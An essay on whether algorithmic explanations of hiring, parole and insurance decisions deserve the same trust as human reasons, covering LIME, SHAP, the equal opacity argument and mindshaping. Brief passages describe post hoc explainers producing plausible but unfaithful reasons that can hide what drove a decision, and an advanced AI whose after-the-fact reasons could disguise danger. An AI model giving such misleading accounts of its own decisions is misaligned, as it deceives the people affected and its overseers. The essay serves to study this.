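# Human and Algorithmic Explanations of Decisions: Reliability, Accountability and Warranted Trust

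## What it means to explain a decision

People can ask for reasons when judges, doctors and recruiters make decisions about them. Organisations now give some of the same decisions to algorithms. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) lists health conditions, prison terms and job applications among the matters on which AI systems decide. Some of these systems come with software that also produces reasons. Both kinds of reason can misstate what led to the decision. A recruiter may be wrong about his own motives, and a program may cite a fact about the applicant that had no effect on the result. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether human reasons still deserve more trust because other people can hold a recruiter to what he has said. They also disagree about what an algorithm's explanation would need to deserve as much trust.

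In a hiring case adapted from Peters, a 25-year-old woman with one year of relevant work experience applies for a post. A recruiter reads her CV, rejects her and tells her she lacked experience. At a second firm, a hiring model, which is a program that has learned from past applications to score new ones, scores the same CV below the pass mark, and she receives an automatic letter with the same reason.

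"She lacked experience" is a reason-giving explanation, which cites a consideration for the decision and leaves out the rest of the process behind it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2018) found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes picked from many. Which causes satisfy them depends on a comparison that the question often leaves unstated. "Lack of experience" may satisfy an applicant who wonders why she was rejected rather than interviewed, but it doesn't explain why she was rejected when a friend with the same single year of experience got an interview, because it is equally true of the friend.

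### Cause, justification and prediction

The recruiter's sentence can be right or wrong in three separate ways.

The reason the recruiter gave may or may not be the cause of his decision. Perhaps he lost interest when he saw the applicant's age, and thought of her thin CV afterwards. If so, and he sincerely believes what he told her, he is confabulating, which means giving a reason that did not produce the decision. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what drove the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and gives an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to another model. Its output will sound right but may not match anything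 the other model did. Such a generator could write the hiring model's rejection letters in the voice of a conscientious recruiter, regardless of what had produced the scores.

A justification, in Miller's usage, shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Whether lack of experience would justify rejecting the applicant depends on the job. If the job needs five years of practice, the rejection is defensible even though the recruiter acted on a dislike of young applicants. If the advertisement asked for no experience, lack of experience is a poor reason for the rejection, even when the recruiter did act on it.

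In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) hold that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases were decided differently. Answers to the second and third questions also help an observer predict decisions in other cases.

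Some researchers use this predictive accuracy as a test of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed an observer, itself a language model, another model's answer to one question. The observer then had to predict that model's answer to a slightly different question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their measure is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the observer predicts 80 decisions in 100 correctly without the explanation and 85 with it, it has improved by 5 out of a possible 20, a score of 25 per cent. Across 18 language models, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives human users the same kind of task.

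Accurate prediction is good evidence about causes, but it can mislead. Suppose the recruiter rejects applicants for being young, and nearly all his young applicants have little experience. "Lack of experience" then predicts most of his decisions correctly, but it wrongly predicts that he will reject a 45-year-old career changer with one year of relevant experience. Someone who checked the stated reason only against typical applicants would miss this error.

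### Opacity and the three kinds of explainer

A decision-maker is opaque when people do not fully know how it works or what its decisions are actually based on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that an algorithm may be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing the model removes only the secrecy. A hiring model of the kind that Peters describes may combine work experience, grades, health record, age and gender, and the effect of each may depend on all the others, so there is no single "effect of experience" to report. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that a person can sometimes read the code of such a model and check its individual coefficients but still not understand how it reached a particular prediction.

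Explanations are also limited in principle. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Lundberg and Lee (2017) similarly argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one cannot serve as its own explanation because people do not understand it. Any explanation short enough to put in a letter therefore leaves something out. The recruiter cannot give a complete explanation either, because a full causal account of his decision would include his nervous system and much of his working life, most of which he cannot inspect.

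The explainers differ in their relationship to the decision. The recruiter made it himself, so he can draw on his memory and on what he believes, rightly or wrongly, about his own habits. He can also act later on the reason he gave.

A post hoc explainer is a separate program that infers an explanation for another model's output after the fact. At the second firm, one program scores the CV and another produces the words "lack of experience". The explainer typically works from the scoring model's inputs and outputs, and it plays no part in the scoring.

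A language model can read a CV, reject the candidate and write a paragraph explaining why, which is a self-explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes free-text rationales from chain-of-thought reasoning and highlights. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps before its answer. Highlights mark the influential words of the input and usually come from post hoc techniques. Sun treats all of these as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of the model's internal workings. The paragraph about the CV is further output from the same network, and showing how it relates to the computation behind the rejection requires separate evidence.

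### How LIME arrives at a reason

The best-known post hoc explainers rely on the idea that a complicated model may follow no simple rule overall and yet behave almost like a straight line near a particular case, as a short stretch of a curve does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which finds that line and presents its coefficients as the explanation.

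Suppose the hiring model scores applicants out of 100, the pass mark is 50, and the applicant scores 30 (all figures here are invented). The explainer uses two facts about her: she has one year of experience and no professional certificate.

LIME first varies the applicant's features, producing one version with six years of experience, one with a certificate and one with both. It runs each version through the hiring model and records the score. It then weights the cases so that those most like the real applicant count most. In the default weighting that Garreau and von Luxburg analyse, each changed feature multiplies the weight by the same factor, which is one half in this example.

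| Experience | Certificate | Weight | Model's score | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 6 years | No | 0.5 | 60 | 62 |
| 1 year | Yes | 0.5 | 36 | 38 |
| 6 years | Yes | 0.25 | 75 | 71 |

The explainer then fits a line of the form score = a + bE + cC, where E is 1 for six years of experience and 0 for one year, and C is 1 with a certificate and 0 without. It chooses a, b and c to minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, which gives score = 29 + 33E + 9C. Extra experience adds 30 points without a certificate and 39 with one. The first comparison counts double because it is closer to the real applicant, so the coefficient of E is (2 × 30 + 39) / 3 = 33. The same calculation for the certificate gives 9.

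Finally, the explainer reads off the coefficients. Experience matters more than three times as much as the certificate, so the letter cites lack of experience. Real uses of LIME differ mainly in scale. The program draws variants at random, often thousands of them, and users can limit how many features the explanation includes.

### How a good fit can name the wrong feature

The line in the table is a close match, missing the applicant's own score by one point and the most distant case by four. Now suppose the hiring model doesn't use experience, but uses age and the certificate.

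This is possible if the explainer's developers took the variants from the files of real past applicants to avoid absurd ones, such as a 25-year-old with twenty years of experience. In those files, the people with one year of experience were 25 and the people with six years were 30. The hiring model received their ages, but the explainer received only experience and the certificate. The table and the letter stay the same. Adding age to the explainer's list would not have solved the problem, because age and experience always change together in these four files. The explainer could assign the 33 points to either, or divide them between the two in any proportion, and fit the data equally well.

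When experience changes and age stays at 25, the four scores are instead 30, 30, 36 and 36, and the coefficient on experience is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this holds generally for the default version of LIME on tabular data, which varies each feature independently. A feature that the model does not use gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME credits unused features only under particular conditions, such as when features move together in the variants, when there are too few variants for the noise to average out, or when the explainer lacks the feature that matters. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) also shows that a badly chosen setting can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

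An explanation can fit a model closely without being faithful to it. Rudin warns that an explanation model can perform almost identically to the original while using completely different features, and Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a misleading explanation can match a model perfectly.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among her features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected score when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

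The difficulty about age and experience returns when an explanation method has to assume something about features not yet known. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example that can be applied to hiring. A model gives 1 to applicants over thirty and 0 to the rest. Half the applicants are over thirty, and they are also the only ones with long experience. An older applicant scores 1 against an average of one half, so the method must divide the remaining half between age and experience. If it infers the unknown features from the known ones, age and experience get a quarter each. If it varies them independently, age gets the whole half and experience gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues defend the second method because, they argue, the question is what the program does with its inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local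 Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, and conclude that no method of this family is free of assumptions. An applicant told only "lack of experience" cannot know which assumption produced that explanation.

### What people want explanations for

How much an unfaithful reason matters depends on what someone means to do with it.

Developers use explanations to find errors, so they need to know what caused a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the test cases, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject and came from the way the messages had been collected. Developers would have missed this fault if they had seen only a plausible justification for each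 classification.

A person who contests a decision needs to know both its cause and its justification. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know that the decision was mistaken, and when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. Society does not always expect one, because explaining takes effort. For example, newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not have to. The rejected applicant meets all three conditions if she suspects that her age counted against her. A letter that gave experience as the reason when the real reason was age would discourage her from making a complaint she was entitled to make.

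A rejected job applicant may prefer to change her own conduct and apply again. If she is told that she lacks experience, she will try to get more. But if the hiring model scores applicants by age, five more years of work will raise her score only because she is older, and she will wrongly conclude that the experience raised it. Taking a second job in the evenings would have given her more experience without raising her score.

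Explanations also help people decide whom to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, which depends on how it handles cases nobody has seen yet. The interests of the two sides can diverge here, because the firm wants the applicant to accept its decision, while she wants to know why it made it. Miller observes that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing one may serve the explainer better than the true cause.

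## The view that people are as opaque as algorithms

The recruiter who turned down the 25-year-old applicant cannot observe the processes in his brain that led him to do so. He gave her a reason anyway, and most people would have found it acceptable. According to the equal opacity argument, they should then accept a comparable reason from the hiring model, because human decisions are as opaque as algorithmic ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) gave the argument its best-known form in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. It has four steps:

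1. People cannot inspect the processes that produce their choices.
2. They give reasons afterwards, and these are often rationalisations.
3. Other people accept such reasons all the same, even for decisions as serious as a prison sentence.
4. It is therefore reasonable to accept comparable reasons from algorithms.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but object to the kind of explanation that regulators have in mind. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, conceded that full technical transparency might be impossible for some AI systems and unhelpful in many cases. The committee nonetheless called it imperative in certain safety-critical fields, and wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems even if they were somewhat less accurate. This might mean delaying the use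 of deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple connected units, until someone could explain their decisions thoroughly. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard because, to their knowledge, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to explain a decision in that much depth. They add that the rule could keep deep networks out of law, medicine and finance, the fields that may benefit most from them.

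### The evidence that people are opaque

Some of the evidence comes from the professions. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who believes that lending decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting and on how much the lender likes the applicant. They also cite a review of research on judges and jurors, which found that prejudicial media coverage affects both groups similarly, although nearly all of them try to be impartial. A sentencing judge can list the factors the law requires and the weight she gave to each, but she cannot observe how she arrived at those weights. A judge may also decide what outcome would be fair and then search the precedents for support. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because the judge may know what moved her and leave it out of the judgment.

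Buckner (2021) makes a similar case from cognitive science in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. Surgeons sometimes treat seizures by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters can then show an instruction such as "get up and walk" to the right half alone. The patient gets up, and the left half, which handles most language but never received the instruction, supplies a plausible reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. Buckner adds that people with ordinary brains will defend a choice they never made if an experimenter secretly swaps their actual choice for another option. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already argued in the 1970s that people often misreport the causes of their behaviour. These experiments show that people confabulate without noticing, but because they were designed to produce confabulation, they don't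 show how often a judge or recruiter does it at work.

Buckner, who asks whether deep networks resemble human minds, thinks that critics often compare the networks with a flattering picture of people. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation". For example, one technique searches for the image to which a single unit in a network responds most strongly. On a Google network, it produced hybrids such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which seemed to show that the network saw the world in an alien way. But when researchers applied a similar technique to a neuron in a living monkey, they got equally strange images. Critics had been comparing the network with what people can report about their own vision, when the fair comparison was with the monkey's neuron.

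This supports the claim that people are opaque, but Buckner does not draw the policy conclusion. He writes that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people.

### Why a reason might be enough

Zerilli and colleagues connect opacity to policy using an account of what reasons are for. They borrow it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. We can explain it in terms of matter and the laws of physics (the physical stance), in terms of its parts and how they work together (the design stance), or in terms of its beliefs and desires, treating it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). Saying that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house is a complete explanation for everyday purposes, and a list of her brain states would only obscure it.

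They argue that the same holds for official decisions. People who come before a court or a licensing authority want to know whether it treated them properly, and for that they need the few considerations that mattered most. If the rejected applicant is told that she lacked experience, she can point to a job that the recruiter overlooked, whereas a scan of the recruiter's brain would give her nothing she could dispute.

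Algorithms can already supply explanations of this form. Zerilli and colleagues give examples from car insurance research. One explanation lists the factors that raised or lowered a driver's predicted chance of an accident, such as age and trips at night, and how much each one counted. From another, the driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. They compare the list of factors to a judge's remarks on sentence, in which the judge also names considerations and indicates their weight. LIME's coefficients for the rejected applicant are the same type of explanation.

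However, an algorithmic explanation can take the same form as a human one without being equally accurate. Buckner describes researchers who recorded people explaining their moves in the video game Frogger and trained a program to attach similar explanations to a neural network's moves. Observers preferred these explanations to more causally accurate ones, although the researchers conceded that they had no direct causal link to the network's decisions. The program would therefore meet a standard that required only that explanations sound like human reasons.

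### Zerilli's test of prediction

Zerilli (2022) closes part of this gap in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is short enough to understand and lets an observer predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. Prediction matters because nobody can judge whether a decision was justified without knowing which factors produced it. If the cited factors did produce it, they should produce the same outcome when events are replayed.

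Suppose a program for parole hearings rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness and they are over 21, and as low-risk otherwise. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will get a low rating, without knowing anything about the program's internal connections. Zerilli adapts this example from a simplified set of rules, but also cites a real American tool that used 137 variables. Researchers could predict its ratings from little more than age and previous convictions.

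Zerilli proposes that the predictions should be at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons that human decision-makers give. This turns equal opacity into a benchmark that an algorithm could fail.

The benchmark lacks a figure for how faithfully human reasons reflect human motives, and Zerilli accepts that this may be impossible to measure. But he sees no basis for thinking that algorithms would do worse. He argues that the systems he discusses, which learn from labelled examples as the hiring model does, are too simple to have deceptive motives and are unlikely to be more complex than human brains.

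Neither ground is conclusive. The hiring model has no motives, but the firm that chooses its explainer does, and Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that a misleading explanation can match a model perfectly, so the firm could choose one that suits its interests. A short reason can also be enough to predict a complicated decision-maker well if the listener already knows a good deal about how such decision-makers think. An applicant who hears "lack of experience" from a recruiter draws on what she knows about jobs and employers, and expects him to make allowances for, say, a long period of unpaid work in the same field. She has no such background knowledge of the hiring model, so it could be harder to predict from a one-line reason even if it is simpler than a brain.

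Zerilli also accepts explanations that predict well but name the wrong factor. He imagines a model that rates prisoners by criminal history and age, both correlated with race, and an explanation that cites race. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable as long as it predicts the ratings. It may well help someone investigating discrimination across many cases, but it would mislead a prisoner about what to contest in his rating. Zerilli asks for accuracy on cases new to the system, but testing on new cases would expose the error only if they included unusual ones, like the 45-year-old career changer in the hiring example.

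### Hill's objection

Even if algorithms pass every such test, it may not follow that people are wrong to ask for more transparency. Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second premise, since two equally opaque decision-makers can still differ in what their opacity might conceal.

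Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who fear that an advanced AI could carry out its instructions in a strange way that destroys humanity, for instance by turning the universe into paper clips. People's unconscious processes are obscure, but nothing in them would lead a human official to choose that. An AI that could give plausible reasons after the fact would worry these writers more, because its reasons could disguise the danger. Zerilli and colleagues had quoted Muehlhauser to show that the brain is a black box, since people duck when someone swings a bat at their eyes and science cannot fully explain how. Hill replies that ducking is stable, much the same in everyone, and harmless.

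The other example is discrimination. Hill grants that if algorithms merely repeated human racism, "people are racist too" would be a powerful reply. He is more concerned that algorithms will create new forms of racism and new ways to hide them. An applicant who suspects a recruiter of disliking young people knows what to look for. But a hiring model might mark down applicants with a certain combination of postcode, school and employment gaps that happens to pick out one ethnic group, and nobody would think to check for it.

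Hill concludes that the transparency required of decision-makers should depend on how stable, uniform and safe they are as a class. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, while developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different goals. He denies that this is a double standard, because he would not entrust decisions to new kinds of people either if they appeared as quickly as AI systems, varied as much and might be as indifferent to human concerns.

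Zerilli and colleagues partly answer this with their view that standards should depend on the stakes. They would require regular independent performance reviews for parole decisions and medical screening, but might accept a simple certificate of competence for a program that ranks web pages. When critics object that one algorithm can affect millions of people, they reply that a supreme court can too, and that both should then meet the stricter standard. That standard would obviously cover an AI that could end humanity. But a judge and a program may decide the same parole case, with the same stakes, and the program may be more likely to go wrong in a way nobody has foreseen. Hill would therefore hold the program to a higher standard, which a rule based only on stakes would not require.

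A better reply is that he describes human uniformity without measuring it. Two recruiters may disagree about the same CV, whereas an unaltered hiring model will normally give it the same score every time. The variety that worries him is mostly between different models. His objection is therefore strongest against new systems and weaker against one that people have observed for years. He accepts that there might be no relevant difference between people and AI if AI were of one kind, changed slowly and had proved equally predictable.

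### Two cases for a stricter standard

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) identifies two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

An explanation from the intentional stance can leave out a fault in a system's design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle to an automatic control system. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. This explanation omits the most important fact, that the designers had let the system rely so heavily on a single sensor.

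Human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation as well. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of a person who shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, not a desire to insult people. They see two differences between programs and people. Engineers can often trace a program's behaviour to its design, while neuroscientists usually cannot do the same for a person's intentions. Engineers can also change the design, so they bear more responsibility for what a program does than anyone bears for the workings of another adult's brain. If decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, the same rule will require more transparency from programs than from people.

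Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard would probably be right if algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would otherwise be little reason to adopt them. They saw no similar case for stricter standards of explanation because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since made that argument, at least about design.

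Zerilli accepts that engineers need a deep understanding of a system to prevent or repair malfunctions, but he distinguishes this purpose from judging whether a decision was justified. The two are hard to separate in the Boeing case, because anyone who asks whether the system was right to push the nose down must also ask whether it should have acted on one sensor. Still, a defender of equal standards could make that criticism in everyday terms, by saying that the system trusted a single source without checking it against another. An investigator might say the same of a careless pilot. The intentional stance may therefore cover more of a system's design than Günther and Kasirzadeh allow.

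Their other case concerns systems that work properly. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 values, each giving the colour of a pixel. Its answer depends partly on one value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another, and multiplied by a third value and the cube root of a fourth. No everyday belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this quantity. Changing a certain pixel to blue may make the network detect a dog in one picture but make no difference in the next, so explaining an answer by such a change does not help anyone predict what the network will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. An explainer could offer an approximation in ordinary words, but nobody could verify that it was faithful, because nobody knows what the quantity means.

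Zerilli would answer that an explanation need not describe a system's internal states if it tracks the system's behaviour. LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and observers could see that this was a bad reason without interpreting any of the classifier's units. Zerilli too would require a deeper explanation where no short one reliably predicts a system's behaviour. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, and much of their disagreement is over how many useful systems are proper black boxes, which is an empirical question.

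As a remedy, Günther and Kasirzadeh want design explanations for proper black boxes, but an ordinary person would learn nothing from the dog detector's formula, and an engineer might not learn much more. Their argument could equally support keeping such systems away from serious decisions.

### What the policy conclusion needs

The third step of the equal opacity argument describes what people accept, but they may accept too little. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) grants that full transparency would be a higher standard than people now meet, but argues for transparency on the ground that opaque decisions can threaten the autonomy of those they affect, whether a person or a program makes them. Holding both to a higher standard would still treat them equally. The first firm could, for example, make its recruiter record his grounds against published criteria before he sees an applicant's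 age.

The argument for asking no more of algorithms than of people also depends on how opaque people are. Evidence from psychology supports the claim that people are often wrong about their reasons, but it does not establish that human decisions are never more transparent than algorithmic ones. Suppose recruiters correctly identified the real cause of 60 in 100 of their rejections, and an explanation tool was correct for 40 in 100 of an algorithm's rejections (both figures are invented). The recruiters would often be wrong, but an applicant would still learn more from them than from the tool.

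The weak claim is enough to refute the assumption that people can look inward and report why they acted. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people overrate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones. The weak claim also justifies testing people and algorithms against the same standard. But a policy of accepting algorithms' present explanations because they match what people offer requires the strong claim to be true, at least for the decisions it covers and in every respect that makes human reasons worth having. The policy also requires an answer to Hill, since equal transparency would not make the hidden processes equally safe.

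The strong claim that people are as opaque as algorithms looks doubtful for committees, because members have to defend their views to each other. Zerilli and colleagues reply that groups demand justifications without always checking their quality. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to let someone push into the queue for a photocopier if she said she had to make copies, which was no real reason. They admit that a queue is not a high-level committee. They also argue that it is unfair to compare one machine with a group of people, but that depends on what the machine replaces. If a firm gives a hiring panel's work to a program, applicants lose the panel's explanations, so the panel is the fair comparison.

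Another objection is that nobody can dismiss, disgrace, fine or imprison an algorithm for its mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such incentives only because their motives can lead them astray, so penalties merely bring them up to the standard of machines. Yet the hiring model needs no bad motive to score applicants by age while its letters give experience as the reason. If the applicant complained about the same mismatch in the recruiter's decisions, the recruiter might start to decide by experience, as he had said he did. Peters argues that the equal opacity argument leaves out this effect of reasons on later conduct.

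## The view that giving reasons makes people act on them

A recruiter who tells an applicant that she lacked experience may read the next CV differently as a result. Peters bases his reply to the equal opacity argument on this possibility. He accepts that people confabulate, and that the recruiter may be wrong about why he rejected her. But giving a reason also commits a person to deciding later cases in the same way. Philosophers call this the regulative function of a reason. It is one form of mindshaping, in which people make their thoughts and conduct fit the beliefs and reasons they have ascribed to themselves, under pressure from others' expectations. The confabulation experiments that Buckner and others rely on mostly tested whether people described a past choice correctly, not whether they later acted in line with that description.

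### From a stated reason to a later decision

Suppose the recruiter rejected the applicant because of her age but sincerely tells her that she lacked experience. By giving this reason, he takes on a social role that comes with obligations. Someone who says he believes it will rain has to agree when asked whether it will rain, and other people may object if he then plans a picnic. Similarly, a recruiter who says he rejected someone for lack of experience has to treat it as a ground for rejecting later applicants.

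Other people hold him to this. Suppose he soon afterwards interviews a 45-year-old with one year of relevant experience, although he has learned nothing new about the job. Peters expects the interviewer's colleagues to criticise him for inconsistency rather than conclude that lack of experience is sometimes a reason for him and sometimes not. Peters argues that this criticism would be hard to explain if people gave reasons only to report what had gone on in their heads.

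The recruiter then looks for experience first and gives it more weight, either to avoid criticism or to keep his word. Peters holds that the recruiter's commitment becomes a cause in its own right, which can combine with whatever drove the first decision or work against it. The reason he gave can therefore become true of later rejections even though it was false of the first.

At the second firm, by contrast, the explainer produces the words "lack of experience", and the hiring model scores the next CV exactly as it would have if no letter had gone out. Peters thinks firms have a motive to keep it that way. They use complicated models because they expect accuracy from them, and a model constrained to match its own short explanation would lose that advantage. Here he grants his opponents that accuracy requires opacity, although he sympathises with Rudin, who doubts it. Developers do have methods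 for feeding explanations back into a model, so the contrast applies to explainers like LIME and not to every possible system.

Zerilli argues that algorithms lack deceptive motives and are probably simpler than brains. Peters replies that mindshaping exists partly to overcome deception and complexity, and that people can predict each other because they work at being predictable. In 2022 he knew of no study that had compared how well human and algorithmic explanations predict decisions, so he describes a mechanism but has no measure of how strong it is.

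### Where the idea comes from

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares everyday talk about beliefs and desires to chess, whereas many philosophers and psychologists have treated it as a kind of amateur science, in which people infer the hidden causes of behaviour in order to predict it. A beginner at chess learns to play by its rules and strategies, and as she improves, she begins to see what her opponents are trying to do. If an opponent makes a nonsensical move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake, rather than trying to work out which private rules he is following, and they settle who it was.

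McGeer argues that people treat each other's reasons in the same way. When someone's conduct does not fit his professed beliefs, they ask for an explanation or an excuse, and if it is a poor one, they demand that he do better. Hypocrisy makes people angry, which would be odd if they only wanted to predict each other, because they could then revise their view of what the hypocrite really believes.

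This also explains why an applicant can infer so much from a recruiter's brief remarks. Both have learned the same norms about what counts as a reason and what follows from it. McGeer points out that people find those from distant cultures harder to understand, and that non-autistic people have as much trouble making sense of autistic people as autistic people have making sense of them. She takes both as signs that understanding depends on shared norms.

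McGeer argues that people speak with authority about their own minds because they shape their own attitudes, not because they see them better than anyone else does. The recruiter can therefore be wrong about himself and keep his authority, as long as he responds when others correct him. But McGeer thinks that even skilled people still need such correction, as good chess players do. If she is right, a recruiter whose decisions nobody reviews has lost much of what keeps his conduct in line with his reasons.

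Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that mindshaping played a role in human evolution. In *Mindshaping*, a review of Zawidzki's 2013 book of the same name, Huebner explains that an observer can rarely infer a belief from an action, because a belief about racial equality, for example, may lead to very different actions depending on what else a person believes and wants. Zawidzki's answer to this problem is that people made themselves easier to understand by imitating and teaching each other and by enforcing norms, until simple methods of interpretation were good enough. Zawidzki and Tison (2025), in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, credit these practices for the human ability to cooperate with strangers on large projects.

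However, people can be easy to cooperate with and still be wrong about themselves. Zawidzki (2018), in *Self-interpretation as software*, starts from evidence that people hold many false beliefs about themselves and that these beliefs persist. He proposes judging them as engineers judge software, by the benefits and drawbacks of what it makes the computer do rather than by how accurately it describes the computer. This supports Peters's claim that a false account of oneself can affect conduct. But it also means that social pressure does not reliably remove false accounts. For example, a recruiter's false belief that he cares only about experience might help him get on with colleagues for years without becoming true.

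Strijbos and de Bruin apply the idea to confabulation. They compare McGeer's account with that of Richard Moran, who traces people's authority about their own minds to their ability to make up their minds by deliberating. They object to Moran's account because deliberation offers little protection against influences that people do not notice. The recruiter can weigh the applicant's experience carefully even though the applicant's age decides the outcome. McGeer's account works better for such cases because it also covers what a person does afterwards.

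They imagine a shopper called Josephine in one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, where people chose among identical pairs of stockings. Josephine picks the pair on the far right because of its position, but says that she prefers its knit. She then brings her conduct into line with this explanation by buying only stockings with that knit and recommending them to her friends. Her explanation of the first choice is still false, but she has earned the right to be believed when she explains later choices the same way. She could also have earned credit by changing her explanation instead, accepting that position had influenced her and saying so if she took part again.

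The recruiter has the same two options. He can begin to decide by experience, or he can admit that he has been deciding by age. Peters's argument depends on the first, since only that would make his original reason true. The rejected applicant would get more from an admission, which would give her grounds for a complaint.

### The recidivism case

Peters's main example is a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Criminal history, age and ethnicity are correlated in the records it learned from. The program relies on ethnicity, but its explainer cites age. The explanation still predicts many decisions correctly, as does that of a recruiter who cites experience but decides by age. It fails when age and ethnicity would lead to different predictions, and it will keep failing unless a programmer finds the mistake.

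A human official might also rate prisoners by ethnicity while sincerely saying that he goes by age. At first, his explanation is as inaccurate as the program's. But he has committed himself to treating age as the reason, and Peters argues that, to the extent that he controls his own conduct, age will help determine his later ratings. His explanation then becomes more accurate without an outsider having to correct it.

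The qualification "part of" matters, as an invented example shows. The official rates 100 prisoners, of whom 40 are young members of an ethnic minority, 10 are older members of it, 10 are young people outside it, and 40 are older people outside it. At first he rates everyone in the minority as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. An observer who expects him to go by age will predict 80 of the 100 ratings correctly. The official then tries to act on his stated reason and starts rating all young prisoners as high-risk, but he still rates everyone in the minority as high-risk too. The observer now predicts 90 ratings correctly.

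The explanation has become more accurate by Peters's measure, and age is a cause of the ratings. Yet every prisoner from the minority is still rated high-risk, and now so are ten young people from outside it. A commitment to consider age does not include a commitment to ignore ethnicity. To get that second commitment from the official, someone would have to notice that he rates older prisoners differently depending on their ethnicity, and ask him why.

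### How much depends on being noticed

A toy model with invented figures illustrates how strongly the argument depends on such questions. Suppose the recruiter claims to give experience 0.8 of the total weight in his decisions but actually gives it 0.2, a gap of 0.6. Whenever someone notices an inconsistency, he corrects himself and the gap halves. Otherwise it stays the same. If the chance of someone noticing is *p* at each decision, then each decision multiplies the expected gap by 1 − *p*/2, and after *n* decisions it is 0.6 × (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ.

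| Later decisions | Expected gap if others notice 30% of the time | Expected gap if others notice 2% of the time | Gap for an explainer with no effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

After ten decisions, the recruiter whose colleagues often notice has closed most of the gap, while the one whose colleagues rarely notice is hardly better than the explainer. The average makes the second recruiter look slightly better than is typical. With a 2 per cent chance of challenge per decision, about 82 in 100 such recruiters would get through all ten decisions unchallenged and still have the full gap of 0.6.

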